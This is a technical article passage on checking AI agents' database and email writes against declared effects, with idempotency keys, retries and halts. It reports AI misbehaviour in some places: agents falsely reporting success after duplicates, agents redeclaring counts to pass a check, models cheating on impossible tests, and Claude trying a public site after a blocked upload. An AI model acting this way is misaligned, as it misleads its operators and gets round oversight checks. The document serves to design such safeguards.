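| Indeterminate | The program can't establish that the record is complete | Roll back |

For Alder, A contains 214 status changes. After the login, E contains 213 of them. With the trigger, E contains all 214 plus 214 new notices, for a total of 428 changes. The verdict in both cases is "diverged".

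The third verdict is necessary because E = A means little if the record has gaps. If nobody is recording changes to the notifications table, E will contain no notices whether or not the trigger adds any.

Before running the command, EffectMatch therefore checks that every route by which the command could cause a lasting change is either observed or blocked. In PostgreSQL, it adds triggers to a fixed set of tables to record changes made by the command or by other triggers. Other restrictions block network access. If the command could use a route that isn't covered, such as an unregistered function or a link to another database, EffectMatch refuses to run it. This makes the verdict more reliable but limits EffectMatch to carefully prepared databases.

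A run on PostgreSQL then goes as follows:

1. EffectMatch checks that the approval is valid and marks it as used.
2. It checks the observation boundary.
3. It locks the observed tables and reads their contents.
4. It runs the command in an open transaction, including any delayed triggers.
5. It works out E from the differences in the tables and compares them with the recorded writes.
6. It compares E with A.
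7. It rechecks the conditions for the run, commits or rolls back, and saves the decision.

The approval in the first step is valid for only one run. It specifies its source, the state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time. Suppose a company approves the payment of an invoice and then puts the vendor on a blocklist. The invoice and amount are the same, but the state of the task has changed, so the approval no longer applies. The approval is also marked as used before the write, so a program that crashes halfway and restarts can't repeat the write without a new approval.

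The recheck in the last step closes a second gap, between the comparison and the commit. EffectMatch issues a permit for the exact result it has compared. In one test, the researchers took a permit issued for a result that set an invoice to "paid" and presented it with a result that set the invoice to "cancelled", which EffectMatch rejected. EffectMatch also rereads the database's configuration, in case someone has changed a permission or a trigger since the second step.

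Later programs check the saved decision before starting any work that depends on the write. This can halt work even when the write was correct. In 90 test runs, the researchers stopped the process after it saved the correct data but before it saved the decision. Dependent work stayed blocked in all 90 because the programs had no record that the write had succeeded.

### What the experiments found

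Zhang and colleagues first tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks, which were importing customers, reorganizing employees, and producing sales and music charts. They worked out the approved changes from the requests and the original data. Then they installed triggers that added an unapproved write, removed a required row or altered a value, without changing the agent's command. Over three repetitions, EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs and committed all nine fault-free runs.

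Without EffectMatch, the same commands committed all 27 faults, even though these runs also used transactions. A transaction ensures that all of a command's changes happen together, but not that they are the right changes. AgentSpec, a tool that applies rules to each command, also let all 27 through. It had stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command, but the changes made by triggers weren't visible there.

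The next test used 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. The researchers omitted a write, duplicated a write, altered a value or changed an unrelated field. In 117 runs, the final data was wrong, and EffectMatch rejected all 117. In another 27 runs, the duplicated write made no difference to the final data, and EffectMatch committed all 27. A simpler method, which discards the work whenever a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 wrong results and blocked 12 of the 27 correct ones.

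The largest test covered 206 tasks, each repeated three times:

| Method | Correct final data in 618 clean runs | Wrong results saved after an omitted write | Wrong results saved after a duplicated write |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 618 | 354 | 138 |
| Discard on a tool error | 597 | 138 | 138 |
| EffectMatch | 618 | 0 | 0 |

The method that discards work after an error discarded 21 clean runs in which the agent had recovered from one. EffectMatch kept them because it checks only the final changes.

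These perfect scores are less impressive because the researchers created every fault, and each fault altered data that EffectMatch was observing. In the 206-task test, the approved changes also came from earlier clean runs of the same tasks. The clean runs in the test replayed the same sequence of tool calls, so they were almost certain to match. The test shows that EffectMatch enforces a correct target when it has one, but not how often a company could write that target in advance. Only the 3 database tasks and 12 business tasks addressed that question. The database benchmark had 18 other tasks that the researchers had not built support for.

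Tests with live agents don't show whether EffectMatch catches real agents' errors, because the agents reached the right result every time. Three agent setups carried out six of the business tasks in 108 runs, half of them with EffectMatch. EffectMatch at first failed to save three of its 54 correct results because the agent never called the tool that ended the task. The researchers changed the software to run the final check automatically, and three repeat runs succeeded.

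They also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time. The complete program stopped every fault in this table:

| Part removed | Fault | Result without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of E with A | The 27 database faults and 117 business faults | All 144 committed |
| Complete record of changes | An extra write | 20 of 20 committed |
| Single use of an approval | A second use of the same approval | 20 of 20 repeated the effect |
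| Permit for one exact result | A different result after the comparison | 20 of 20 committed |
| New check of the boundary | A permission change during the run | 20 of 20 committed |
| Saved decision | A later program that depends on the write | 20 of 20 went ahead |

Zhang and colleagues chose each fault to exploit the missing part, so the table shows that the parts do different jobs but doesn't measure how often each would be needed. The comparison is the main safeguard against ordinary mistakes like the Alder ones. The researchers note that a plain test inside a transaction can also reject an extra write if the test has the same approved changes and a complete record. A company could therefore start with something close to the SQL example and add the other parts where reused approvals or changing permissions are a realistic danger.

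### Cases that look identical beforehand

The program sometimes has to make the change before it can judge it, because a harmful action can look like a clean one until it runs. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of look-alike actions to review, each with one clean action and one with hidden harmful effects. The model admitted 8 of the 38 clean actions and stopped 30 of the 38 harmful ones. Comparing the changes after execution gave the right answer for all 76 actions.

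The model's total of 8 + 30 = 38 was not a matter of skill. For any reviewer who has only the information available beforehand and allows x pairs,

clean actions admitted + harmful actions stopped = x + (38 − x) = 38

A reviewer who flipped a coin for each pair would also get 38 out of 76 on average, so the model's results reflect only how cautious it was.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state the limit in general terms. Let H be the full history of a run and π(H) the part that a checker can see. If one history H breaks a rule, another history H′ doesn't, and

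π(H) = π(H′)

then the checker can't reliably decide which run to allow.

Another way to put it comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*. They distinguish the effects that an action a requests, Req(a), from the effects it actually has when the system is in state S, Eff(S, a). A limit that someone sets on the request controls the result only if

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

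The action must do only what it requests. The 214 notices break this condition, so approving the deactivation doesn't limit what the trigger does.

A better pre-write check could tell some of the pairs apart. For example, it might predict the notices by reading the trigger's code. But that code may call other functions, and its behavior may depend on data in several tables. To predict the effects with certainty, the program would have to work out everything the database would do, and the most reliable way to find that out is to run the write in a transaction. A test on a copy would help only if the copy had the same data, triggers and settings as the live system.

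The login is a harder case because the information doesn't exist yet. When the probe runs, the system is in the same state whether or not a user will log in one second later, so a pre-write check can't determine which will happen, however much it reads. A lock can keep the account from changing between the check and the write, but then the program is controlling what happens next as well as checking.

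Checking after execution has a similar limit, but it affects fewer cases. If a trigger writes to a file outside the observation boundary, the run looks the same as one without that write. The comparison caught all the hidden effects in the 38-pair test because they were all inside the boundary.

### What SecureClaw, Cordon and Atomix hold back

Three other research systems also delay an agent's actions, but they hold back different things.

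*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can only propose an action. The system holds back the request until all of it, including the recipient and the content, passes a set of rules. A separate program, the only one with access to the outside service, then sends the request, unless it has changed since the approval. The system is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it lowered the success rate of such attacks from 31.48% to 0.64%.

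SecureClaw doesn't examine a request's effects. It would block the Alder command if an attacker added an account to it after approval, but it would release the unaltered command, and the trigger would still create the notices. Ma and Schmid don't claim that an action the rules allow is always what the user meant.

Cordon holds back a task's effects until the task ends, then checks them all together before releasing any. It changes files in a temporary copy and places outgoing messages in an outbox. Checking the effects together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable, but together they would send information derived from the key to other people.

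Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows they built. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's rules are general policies, such as a limit on how many files a task may delete. A command that also deactivated Alderbrook's 17 accounts might stay well below such a limit, so Cordon would need the Alder declaration as an additional rule to catch it.

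*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with several agents or plans running at the same time. It makes an agent's actions final only when no earlier work on the same data can still interfere. In a test with emails, it sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. It doesn't check whether an action has the right content, but it lets a company add its own test before the final step, which could compare the action's effects with the agent's declaration.

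How much that comparison could prevent depends on the type of action. Atomix holds back emails and money transfers because nobody can undo them. It carries out reversible actions immediately and cancels them if the task fails. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a hotel as part of a trip. The hotel receives the booking before the final test, so if the test finds a mismatch, Atomix can only cancel the booking, and the customer may have to pay a fee.

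## Checking actions that cannot be held or undone

A database can hold an update open while the checking program compares its effects with the declaration. Most outside services do not allow this. A mail service may deliver a message within seconds of accepting it, and a rollback cannot recall it. Many payments and remote deletions cannot be undone either.

Suppose the employee wants the agent to email a notice to the holders of Alder's 214 closed accounts and then delete their contact addresses. The program puts all the notices into one request. The mail service accepts 130 of them, then the connection drops, and the program gets only a timeout error. It would get the same error if the service had accepted none or all 214. If the program repeats the request, 130 people receive the notice twice. If it gives up, the other 84 never receive it, and if the agent then deletes the addresses, nobody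 can write to them later.

The Amazon Web Services guideline *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* calls it relatively simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request and never repeating it, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Performing it exactly once, as the notices require, is harder.

If the program sends each notice in its own request, only one notice is in doubt. The program then has 129 confirmations, no reply about notice 130, and 84 notices it hasn't sent yet. Searching the service's list of sent mail may not show whether notice 130 was sent. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations in which such a search finds nothing. The table shows how many copies the recipient ends up with in each. A key here is an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request.

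| What happened to the first request | Resend with the same key | Resend with a new key or none | Don't resend |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The service is still processing it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The notice went out but isn't visible yet | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if it carries the original key or there is proof that the first request has ended without any effect, and a search that finds nothing does not count as proof.

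### Building the request from the declaration

Because nobody can recall a sent notice, the program should control exactly what goes out. It can build the requests from a declaration like this one:

```
operation:    send one email per account
recipients:   contact addresses of the 214 listed accounts
text:         closing notice, version 2
count:        214
keys:         alder-closing/<account number>
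```

The program takes the account numbers from the closing list, looks up the addresses and fills in the approved text. The agent doesn't write the requests, so it can't add a recipient or promise a refund. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with EffectMatch on a request with an extra field nobody had approved. The extra effect occurred in all 20 runs when the request was executed directly, and in none when EffectMatch built the request from the approved changes.

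All requests should pass through a single gateway program that holds the only credentials for the mail service, because mail the agent sent by another route would be missing from the gateway's records. The gateway saves each notice's account number and key before sending it. If the gateway crashes, the program that takes over can use these records to identify which notices may already have gone out.

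### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an account to "inactive" is idempotent, but sending an email is not. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, define an idempotency key as a unique value that a client creates so that the service can recognize a repeated request. For one of the notices, it works like this:

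1. The gateway creates the key "alder-closing/50117", saves it and sends it with the notice.
2. The service hasn't seen this key before, so it sends the email and stores the key with its reply.
3. The connection drops and the reply is lost.
4. The gateway repeats the request with the same key.
5. The service recognizes the key and returns the stored reply without sending another email.

Under the draft standard, a service should return an error if a retry arrives while the first request is still running, or if the same key arrives with different content. The second rule stops a program from changing the notice between attempts.

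Repeated errors under the same idempotency key can be misleading because they may all come from one attempt. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company stores the first result for a key, even if it is a server error, and returns that result each time the key is reused.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and the mail service Resend for 24 hours. Nylas keeps them for one hour, according to its *Idempotent send requests* (2026), and Brevo, another mail service, for 30 minutes. If the program halts at 5 p.m. and an employee deals with it at 9 the next morning, a Nylas or Brevo key no longer protects against a duplicate. The gateway should therefore save the expiry time with the key.

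Using one key for a whole batch can also prevent a retry from finishing the batch. Brevo uses a single key for the entire batch and rejects any repeat of it. If a service with this rule stopped after sending 130 of 214 notices, a retry with the same key wouldn't deliver the other 84. A separate key for each notice avoids this but takes more requests. Resend's *Batch Idempotency Keys* gives a limit of 100 emails per call, so 214 notices would take three calls in batches or 214 calls individually.

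The best evidence for keys comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026). Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes with simulated services for mail, billing and other work, and made requests fail in various ways. When only a few services accepted keys, four models caused duplicates in 28% of the episodes with faults. When every service accepted them, the rate fell to 4%. In 432 cases, an agent reused its original key after a request that took effect late, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

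A misleading label can stop a model from reusing the right key, which is a good reason to let the gateway manage the keys. Liu and colleagues showed models a valid key alongside one that didn't belong to the request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

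### When a correct write looks like a failure

If a service doesn't accept keys, the program has to read the state back to find out what happened. Many services show changes only after a delay, a property called eventual consistency. If the delay is λ, a read at time t shows only changes that took effect before t − λ.

Suppose the list of sent mail is two minutes behind. The service sends notice 130 at 10:00:00, and the program checks the list at 10:00:30. The list only includes mail sent by 9:58:30, so the notice is missing. A program that treats this as a failure will send a second copy. In Li's tests, agents checked before repeating a request whose reply had been lost. They caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when reads lagged, compared with 0.8% when reads were up to date.

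The request may also still be waiting at the service. If the program sent it at time t₀ and the service needs at most Δ to carry it out, a read is conclusive only from

t₀ + Δ + λ

With Δ = 90 seconds and λ = 120 seconds, the program has to wait three and a half minutes and treat any "not found" result before then as "unknown".

Few services publish a maximum for Δ, and Li proves that without a maximum, reading alone can't guarantee exactly one copy. The first request may be lost, or it may take effect much later. Until a delayed request takes effect, every read gives the same result in both cases. A program that always finishes the job must eventually resend a lost notice, so it will resend a delayed one at the same moment, and the recipient will get two copies. Without a key, the program can avoid this only by sometimes leaving the job unfinished.

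In the tests, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of the episodes in which a request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour before checking got exactly one copy of everything in 84% of episodes, but the episodes lasted 50 simulated minutes on average. Using keys produced exactly one copy in 92% of episodes and took about one minute.

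Checking a write by reading it back can be worse than having no check if the read lags. When the first request had at least partly taken effect, agents using the strongest models created duplicates in about 30% of episodes if they could read the write back, compared with 13% if they had no way to check. The rate was lower without a check because the agents usually asked a human operator instead.

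### Checking before a retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana put such a check between the agent and its tools in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, published in August 2026. After an unclear reply, a read-only verifier tests the postcondition and returns one of three answers:

- True: the change is there. The program records a success and doesn't retry.
- False: the change is not there. The program repeats the request with the same key.
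- Unknown: the read doesn't settle the question. The program waits and checks again.

When the attempts run out, the published procedure returns "failure" even if the last answer was "unknown". For the Alder notices it should return "unknown", because a later program could respond to "failure" by sending them again.

The researchers tested this with a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create and activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator caused timeouts, delayed visibility, partly completed writes and conflicts with other programs. The chance of a timeout, for example, was 5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium and 35% at high. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each agent did each task 25 times at each level, for 300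 runs in all.

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, without → with verifier | Successful runs, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% → 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% → 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% → 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% → 16% | 96% → 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% → 20% | 96% → 100% |

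Duplicates became less common in every setting, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for the customer task at the low and medium levels. The effect on lost actions is less clear because the researchers didn't count them separately. A missing message would make a run fail, but an extra one might too, so the rise from 64% to 100% could reflect fewer duplicates as well as fewer omissions.

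In a separate test of the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs. An agent that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72%, and one that retried without checking succeeded in 58%. Checking seems to account for most of the benefit, while each retry creates another chance of a duplicate.

The blind agent was a weak baseline. In Li's tests, the strongest models usually checked without help and caused duplicates in only 0.5% of the cases where a reply was lost after the change had taken effect. But Li had told the models to make every action happen exactly once. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) found less checking. Agents called a designated checking tool before repeating the operation in only 60 of 310 episodes with an unclear reply. That count is rough because it relies on the tools' names, but the two best agents also completed only about half of these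 tasks, compared with 11 of 12 when replies were clear. The gateway should therefore run the verifier itself.

### What the agent reports afterwards

An agent that doesn't know what happened may still tell the employee that everything went well. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested whether verification makes final reports more accurate. The simulated tools sometimes reported success when the change had not taken effect, or failure when it had. Each model did the same task with and without access to reliable evidence about the actual state. Over 144 matched pairs, this evidence reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.78 percentage points.

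The reduction varied widely between models, from 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model received the same evidence, but it already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors without it.

In a smaller test, which is closer to the case of the 130 notices, the tool completed only part of the work but its reply overstated the result. Verification reduced incorrect claims by 52 points over 27 pairs (95% confidence interval 26 to 78). Wang created the false replies, so these results don't show how often real services send them.

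### Containing the damage

EffectMatch combines several of these measures, but what it can do about a mismatch depends on the backend, the system that stores or carries out the change. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three classes:

| Class | What EffectMatch can control | What it does on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Promotable | It can inspect a provisional result before making it permanent, as with a database transaction or a draft on a server | Discards the result |
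| Mediated | All requests go through its gateway, which builds them from the approved changes and prevents repeats from having a second effect | Records the mismatch and blocks later steps |
| Opaque | It can restrict the requests it sends, but lacks full control and can't inspect the result first | Does the same, using whatever evidence is available |

The class depends on both the service and the company's setup. A mail service that accepts keys can be mediated if every message goes through the gateway, but it becomes opaque if the agent has its own password.

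The researchers tested reading back on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track tasks in entries called issues. They used eight kinds of change, such as creating, renaming or closing an issue, and ran each five times under each of three conditions. After each request, EffectMatch read the issue's title, text, status, labels and assigned people. In 40 normal runs, all the fields matched and the next step could go ahead. In another 40, the researchers changed the title separately, and EffectMatch detected every mismatch. In the last 40, EffectMatch couldn't read the issue at all. In all 80 abnormal runs, it blocked the next step and any automatic resending.

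The changes on GitHub stayed in place in all of these runs. The comparison couldn't show who had changed the title, and it would have missed anything outside the five fields, such as a comment. In a separate simulated test, a remote service produced an extra, unapproved effect. EffectMatch stopped the dependent step in all 20 runs, but the extra effect remained each time.

For outside services, detecting a mismatch limits the damage but doesn't undo it. If the closing notice has the wrong date, a check after sending can stop the agent from deleting the addresses, so the company can still send a correction. But 214 people will already have received the wrong date. Similarly, a customer who is charged twice goes without the money until the refund arrives.

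EffectMatch requires a new approval for every retry, while Liu and colleagues' looser rule permits a retry with the original key. For notice 130, the looser rule seems better while the key is valid, because a repeat can't produce a second copy and a halt would leave 84 people waiting. The stricter rule makes more sense when the key may have expired or the service doesn't clearly guarantee how it handles repeats.

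### Stage, delay, split or ask a person

If the mail service supports drafts, the program can create the 214 notices as drafts, compare their recipients and text with the declaration, and send them only if they match. A mismatch at this point halts the program before any notice goes out. Sending the drafts can still time out, so the program needs idempotency keys here as well.

If an action has no draft stage, it may be possible to delay it, which helps only if someone uses the time to check. Delays particularly suit deletions, where the danger is deleting the wrong object. Deleting the same object twice has no further effect under the usual rules of the web, so Stripe doesn't use idempotency keys for deletions. The program could first make the contact addresses inaccessible and delete them a week later, giving the company time to notice a mistake. For email, it could schedule the notices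 an hour ahead if the service allows cancellation.

When an action has many similar parts, the program can carry out a small batch first. For example, it might send ten notices, wait until it can read the results conclusively, and compare them with the expected effects before sending the other 204. If the text contains the wrong date, ten people get a bad notice instead of 214.

A first batch is much less useful against errors that affect only a few items. If k of N notices are wrong and the program picks n of them at random, the chance that the batch includes at least one wrong notice is

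1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. With six wrong addresses among 214 notices, a batch of ten includes one only about 25% of the time. The program should therefore still compare every address with the declaration before sending anything.

A single large payment or the deletion of an entire database can't start with a small batch. If the service offers neither a draft nor a delay, a person should decide whether the program sends the request. Next to the declaration, that person needs to see the exact recipient and amount, or the object to be deleted, and a warning that the action can't be reversed.

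## Responding to a mismatch

A halt prevents the write but leaves the job unfinished. The right next step depends on what caused the mismatch. The agent's action may be wrong, the declaration may be wrong, or both may have been right until the data changed.

### Finding the cause

Each of these could happen in the Alder job:

- Wrong action. The command has no client filter and selects 3,871 accounts instead of 214.
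- Wrong expectation. The employee sent an old closing list. Alder has opened six accounts since then, so a correct search for its accounts finds 220.
- Changed world. A login switches one listed account from "active" to "verifying", so a correct command selects 213.

The size of the difference doesn't identify the cause, because a faulty command could also select 213 or 220 accounts. The program has to look at the accounts that are included in only the command's selection or only the declaration. If an earlier probe recorded the missing account as active, the data has changed. If the 3,657 extra accounts belong to other clients, the command is wrong.

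The six extra accounts carry Alder's name but aren't on the list, which suggests that the list is out of date. But the employee may have left them out on purpose, or someone may have entered Alderbrook accounts under the wrong name. The database doesn't show which explanation is right, so the program has to ask the employee.

If the expectation is wrong, asking the agent to try again achieves nothing. In a customer-service test from *TACT-Bench* (2026), an agent tried to issue a refund that the company had already approved. It had identified the customer, read back the amount and received a clear yes. A checker blocked the refund three times because it mistakenly required evidence of a claim review. Reading the order details didn't help, and the agent passed the customer to a human colleague.

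In *Authority at Commit Time*, if something that a proposal depends on has changed, the agent discards the attempt, loads the current data and starts again. If the data is current but the proposal fails a check, the agent reworks it, or the system blocks it or refers it to someone with more authority.

There are five possible responses to a halt:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
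| Probe again | The data may have changed, or the probe failed | A listed account is "verifying" and may soon be active again |
| Let the agent revise the action | The command departs from a sound declaration | The client filter is missing |
| Refuse and explain | No revision could make the action acceptable | The agent wants to delete accounts that the company must keep |
| Ask a person | The expectation may be wrong, or the job would grow | Six accounts in Alder's name are not on the list |
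| End the task | A lasting effect has no explanation, or the attempts have run out | Customers of other clients have received closing notices |

### When the agent declares 3,871

After the halt at 3,871, the agent can most easily pass the check by declaring 3,871 as the expected count. The probe then matches, and the program deactivates every active account in the table. The agent may do this without intending to deceive, because it concludes that its first count was too low.

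*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives a reason to expect such behavior. It tested models on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often. The tasks used software tests rather than declared effects, but an agent facing a halt has a similar choice between reporting failure and satisfying the check by other means.

Repeated feedback can make this worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrites prompts and another grades the changes. Wahi warns that because the rewriting model retains the objections to its earlier drafts, its revisions can move toward satisfying the grader instead of improving the prompt.

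An agent can also adjust the command to fit the declared number. If it limits the faulty command to 214 rows, the count matches, but the database picks an arbitrary 214 of the 3,871 accounts. The agent could instead split the work into 19 commands of at most 214 accounts each, with a new declaration for each. Four rules together prevent these evasions.

The declaration should be frozen, so that the agent can propose a new version but can't edit or replace the old one. As long as the frozen version lists the account numbers, an arbitrary selection of 214 accounts won't match it. Approvals need the same protection. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules and accepts a customer's confirmation only once, and only for the exact action and data the customer saw.

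**Any changed number should have a new source.** A new closing list from the employee would count, but the probe's result would not, because it only repeats what the command selects. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a way to enforce this. When its software rejects a tool call, it returns the rule that failed and the tables the new values should come from. The agent then writes a query to derive the values, and the software checks both the result and the origin of the data. For Alder, such a check could reject any account number that doesn't come from an approved list.

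**Limit the attempts.** Suppose each wrong revision has a 5% chance of passing the check, which is an invented figure, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n wrong revisions passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 14% for three revisions and 64% for twenty. Wahi's system allows three attempts for each kind of rejection, then restores the last working version. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that uses up its retries triggers a permanent block and alerts a person.

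The limit should apply to the whole task, across all tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to do the same thing after a denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

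**Send any enlarged scope to a person.** Let D be the frozen set of changes and D′ the proposed new set. The program may accept D′ without asking only if

D′ ⊆ D

and a source supports every removal. Each change includes the new value, so switching from "inactive" to "deleted" also enlarges the scope, even if the accounts stay the same. A smaller set is safer but leaves work undone. If the program closes only 213 accounts, its final report has to name the one it left open.

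### What agents can repair

Most halts don't require a new declaration, because the agent only has to correct its action. The best figures on how often this works come from a test of StateMirror, the program that checks a coding agent's assumptions before an action runs. Shan and colleagues selected 100 faulty actions, 25 from each of four coding agents, and gave the agents each action with its context and StateMirror's warning. The agents corrected 95 of them.

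| Missing item | Corrected |
|---|---|
| File | 27 of 27 |
| Package or module | 44 of 48 |
| Name inside a package | 24 of 25 |

In four of the five failures, the agent replaced one nonexistent name with another. In the fifth, it repeated the original mistake. Seven of the 95 corrected actions had a new error, so the program has to check each revision as strictly as the first attempt.

In live runs of SWE-agent, StateMirror blocked 46 faulty actions, and in 45 of those cases (97.8%) the agent's first replacement action removed the fault and ran successfully.

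These figures measure whether the new action works, not whether it helps the user. In another test, agents attempted 79 tasks with and without blocking. They solved 48 either way, but blocking saved time.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and found that agents did much worse after breaking a rule. When the program returned only a notice that it had not executed the call, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%).

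The two studies used different models and tasks, and many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead. For example, revising a call cannot make a non-refundable ticket refundable. Of 1,613 denials, the researchers attributed only 252 to the values in the call. In the rest, the agent needed to use another tool, complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval, or make no call at all.

A missing file is easier to fix than a wrong intention because the warning shows which assumption was false, and the right answer is usually somewhere in the project. The agent can list the folder, find the correct name and test it without changing its goal. If the agent wrongly intends to close Alderbrook's accounts as part of Alder's, nothing in the system contradicts that intention, so searching the accounts table may not correct it. The halt message can show that 17 accounts are not on the list,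 but the agent may conclude that the list is incomplete.

A program can sometimes find a permitted action by itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed the 252 denials caused by wrong values and searched for small changes that would satisfy the rules. They found such changes for 88 of the denials, and most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. But a permitted action isn't always the intended one. If the only rule for Alder were a limit of 214 accounts, such a search could propose any 214 accounts in the table.

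### Why some failures should end the run

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, treat failures differently depending on when they occur. In their system, the agent first writes a plan, and a separate program tries to prove that the plan follows the company's rules. During the work, a monitor checks each tool call in two steps:

1. Before the call, it tests the precondition and the rules. If the call would break one, the monitor blocks it and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then use the plan to find another way forward.
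2. After the call, it tests the postcondition. If this doesn't hold, the run ends.

For example, an agent may try to cancel a flight reservation without checking whether the customer has already flown. The monitor blocks the call, and the agent then checks. But if the cancellation tool runs and returns a reservation that isn't cancelled, the system stops.

Blocking didn't prevent the agents from finishing their work. On 50 airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash reached the intended result in 62% both with and without the monitor, but the monitor raised the share that also followed every rule from 38% to 62%. The researchers supplied the rules and corrected some of them while reviewing the results, so full compliance means only that the agent followed those rules. The experiments didn't compare ending a run with continuing after a failed postcondition, so the case for ending it rests on two arguments.

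One argument is that trying again is riskier after a call has run, because another attempt may add a second effect to the first. A blocked call has changed nothing, so trying again only takes time. This argument doesn't apply to a held write, because the program can roll it back.

The other argument concerns trust in the tools. A blocked call usually means that the agent made a mistake, which it may be able to fix. He et al. take a failed postcondition to mean that the tool doesn't follow its contract. The proof of the plan depends on that contract, so the remaining steps are no longer safe to rely on. This applies even after a rollback. In the earlier example, rerunning the command would make the trigger add the 214 notices again. The agent might then turn off the trigger, which other departments may need.

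But a postcondition can also fail when the tool works as intended. If a login during the Alder write leaves 213 changed accounts instead of 214, the program can safely start again once it has rolled back the write. A service with delayed updates may still show the old data, in which case the program should wait and read again. The program should end the run if the unexpected effect is permanent or if nobody can explain it.

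Soteria also lets the agent retry after an execution error such as a network timeout. Retrying a payment or message risks duplicating it, as described for Alder's closing notices. Sankar and colleagues' program prevents the agent from automatically repeating an operation by keeping it reserved while its outcome is unknown.

### Errors that agents correct without help

A check can also interrupt an agent that would have noticed its own mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The agents corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks.

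The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are well behind current models, which may correct their errors more often.

Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they corrected all their errors and 20.6% of runs where they corrected none. Easier tasks could explain part of this gap, and the researchers didn't test the effect of intervening.

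The study gives good reason not to halt an agent at every error, but only weak support for letting a mismatched write go ahead. In one of the recorded errors, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, which did no harm. Reactivating Alderbrook's accounts two steps after deactivating them also counts as a correction, but the deactivation may already have done harm. The agent should therefore be free to search, read and redraft, and the program should halt it only when it submits a write. Only submitted writes should count toward the limit on attempts.

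Duan and colleagues also built a program to predict which errors an agent would correct. Depending on the model, it missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that the agent never corrected. The program is therefore too unreliable to justify letting a mismatched write through.

### What a halt must preserve

The program should save a record of the halt outside the agent's conversation, since the agent may restart or another agent may take over the job. The record needs to include the frozen declaration, the exact command, the probe results with their times, and every later attempt and decision.

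The halt also has to block the steps that depend on the write. For Alder, those steps are sending the closing notices and deleting the contact addresses. EffectMatch, the program by Zhang and colleagues, does this with its saved decisions. Work for other clients can continue if it doesn't depend on the halted write.

The message should show the declared and observed effects side by side:

```
HALTED BEFORE WRITING     attempt 1 of 3

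                          declared        observed
accounts to deactivate    214             3,871
source                    closing list    probe, 10:02

selected but not listed:  3,657, all from other clients
listed but not selected:  0
changes made so far:      none
also blocked:             closing notices, address deletion
```

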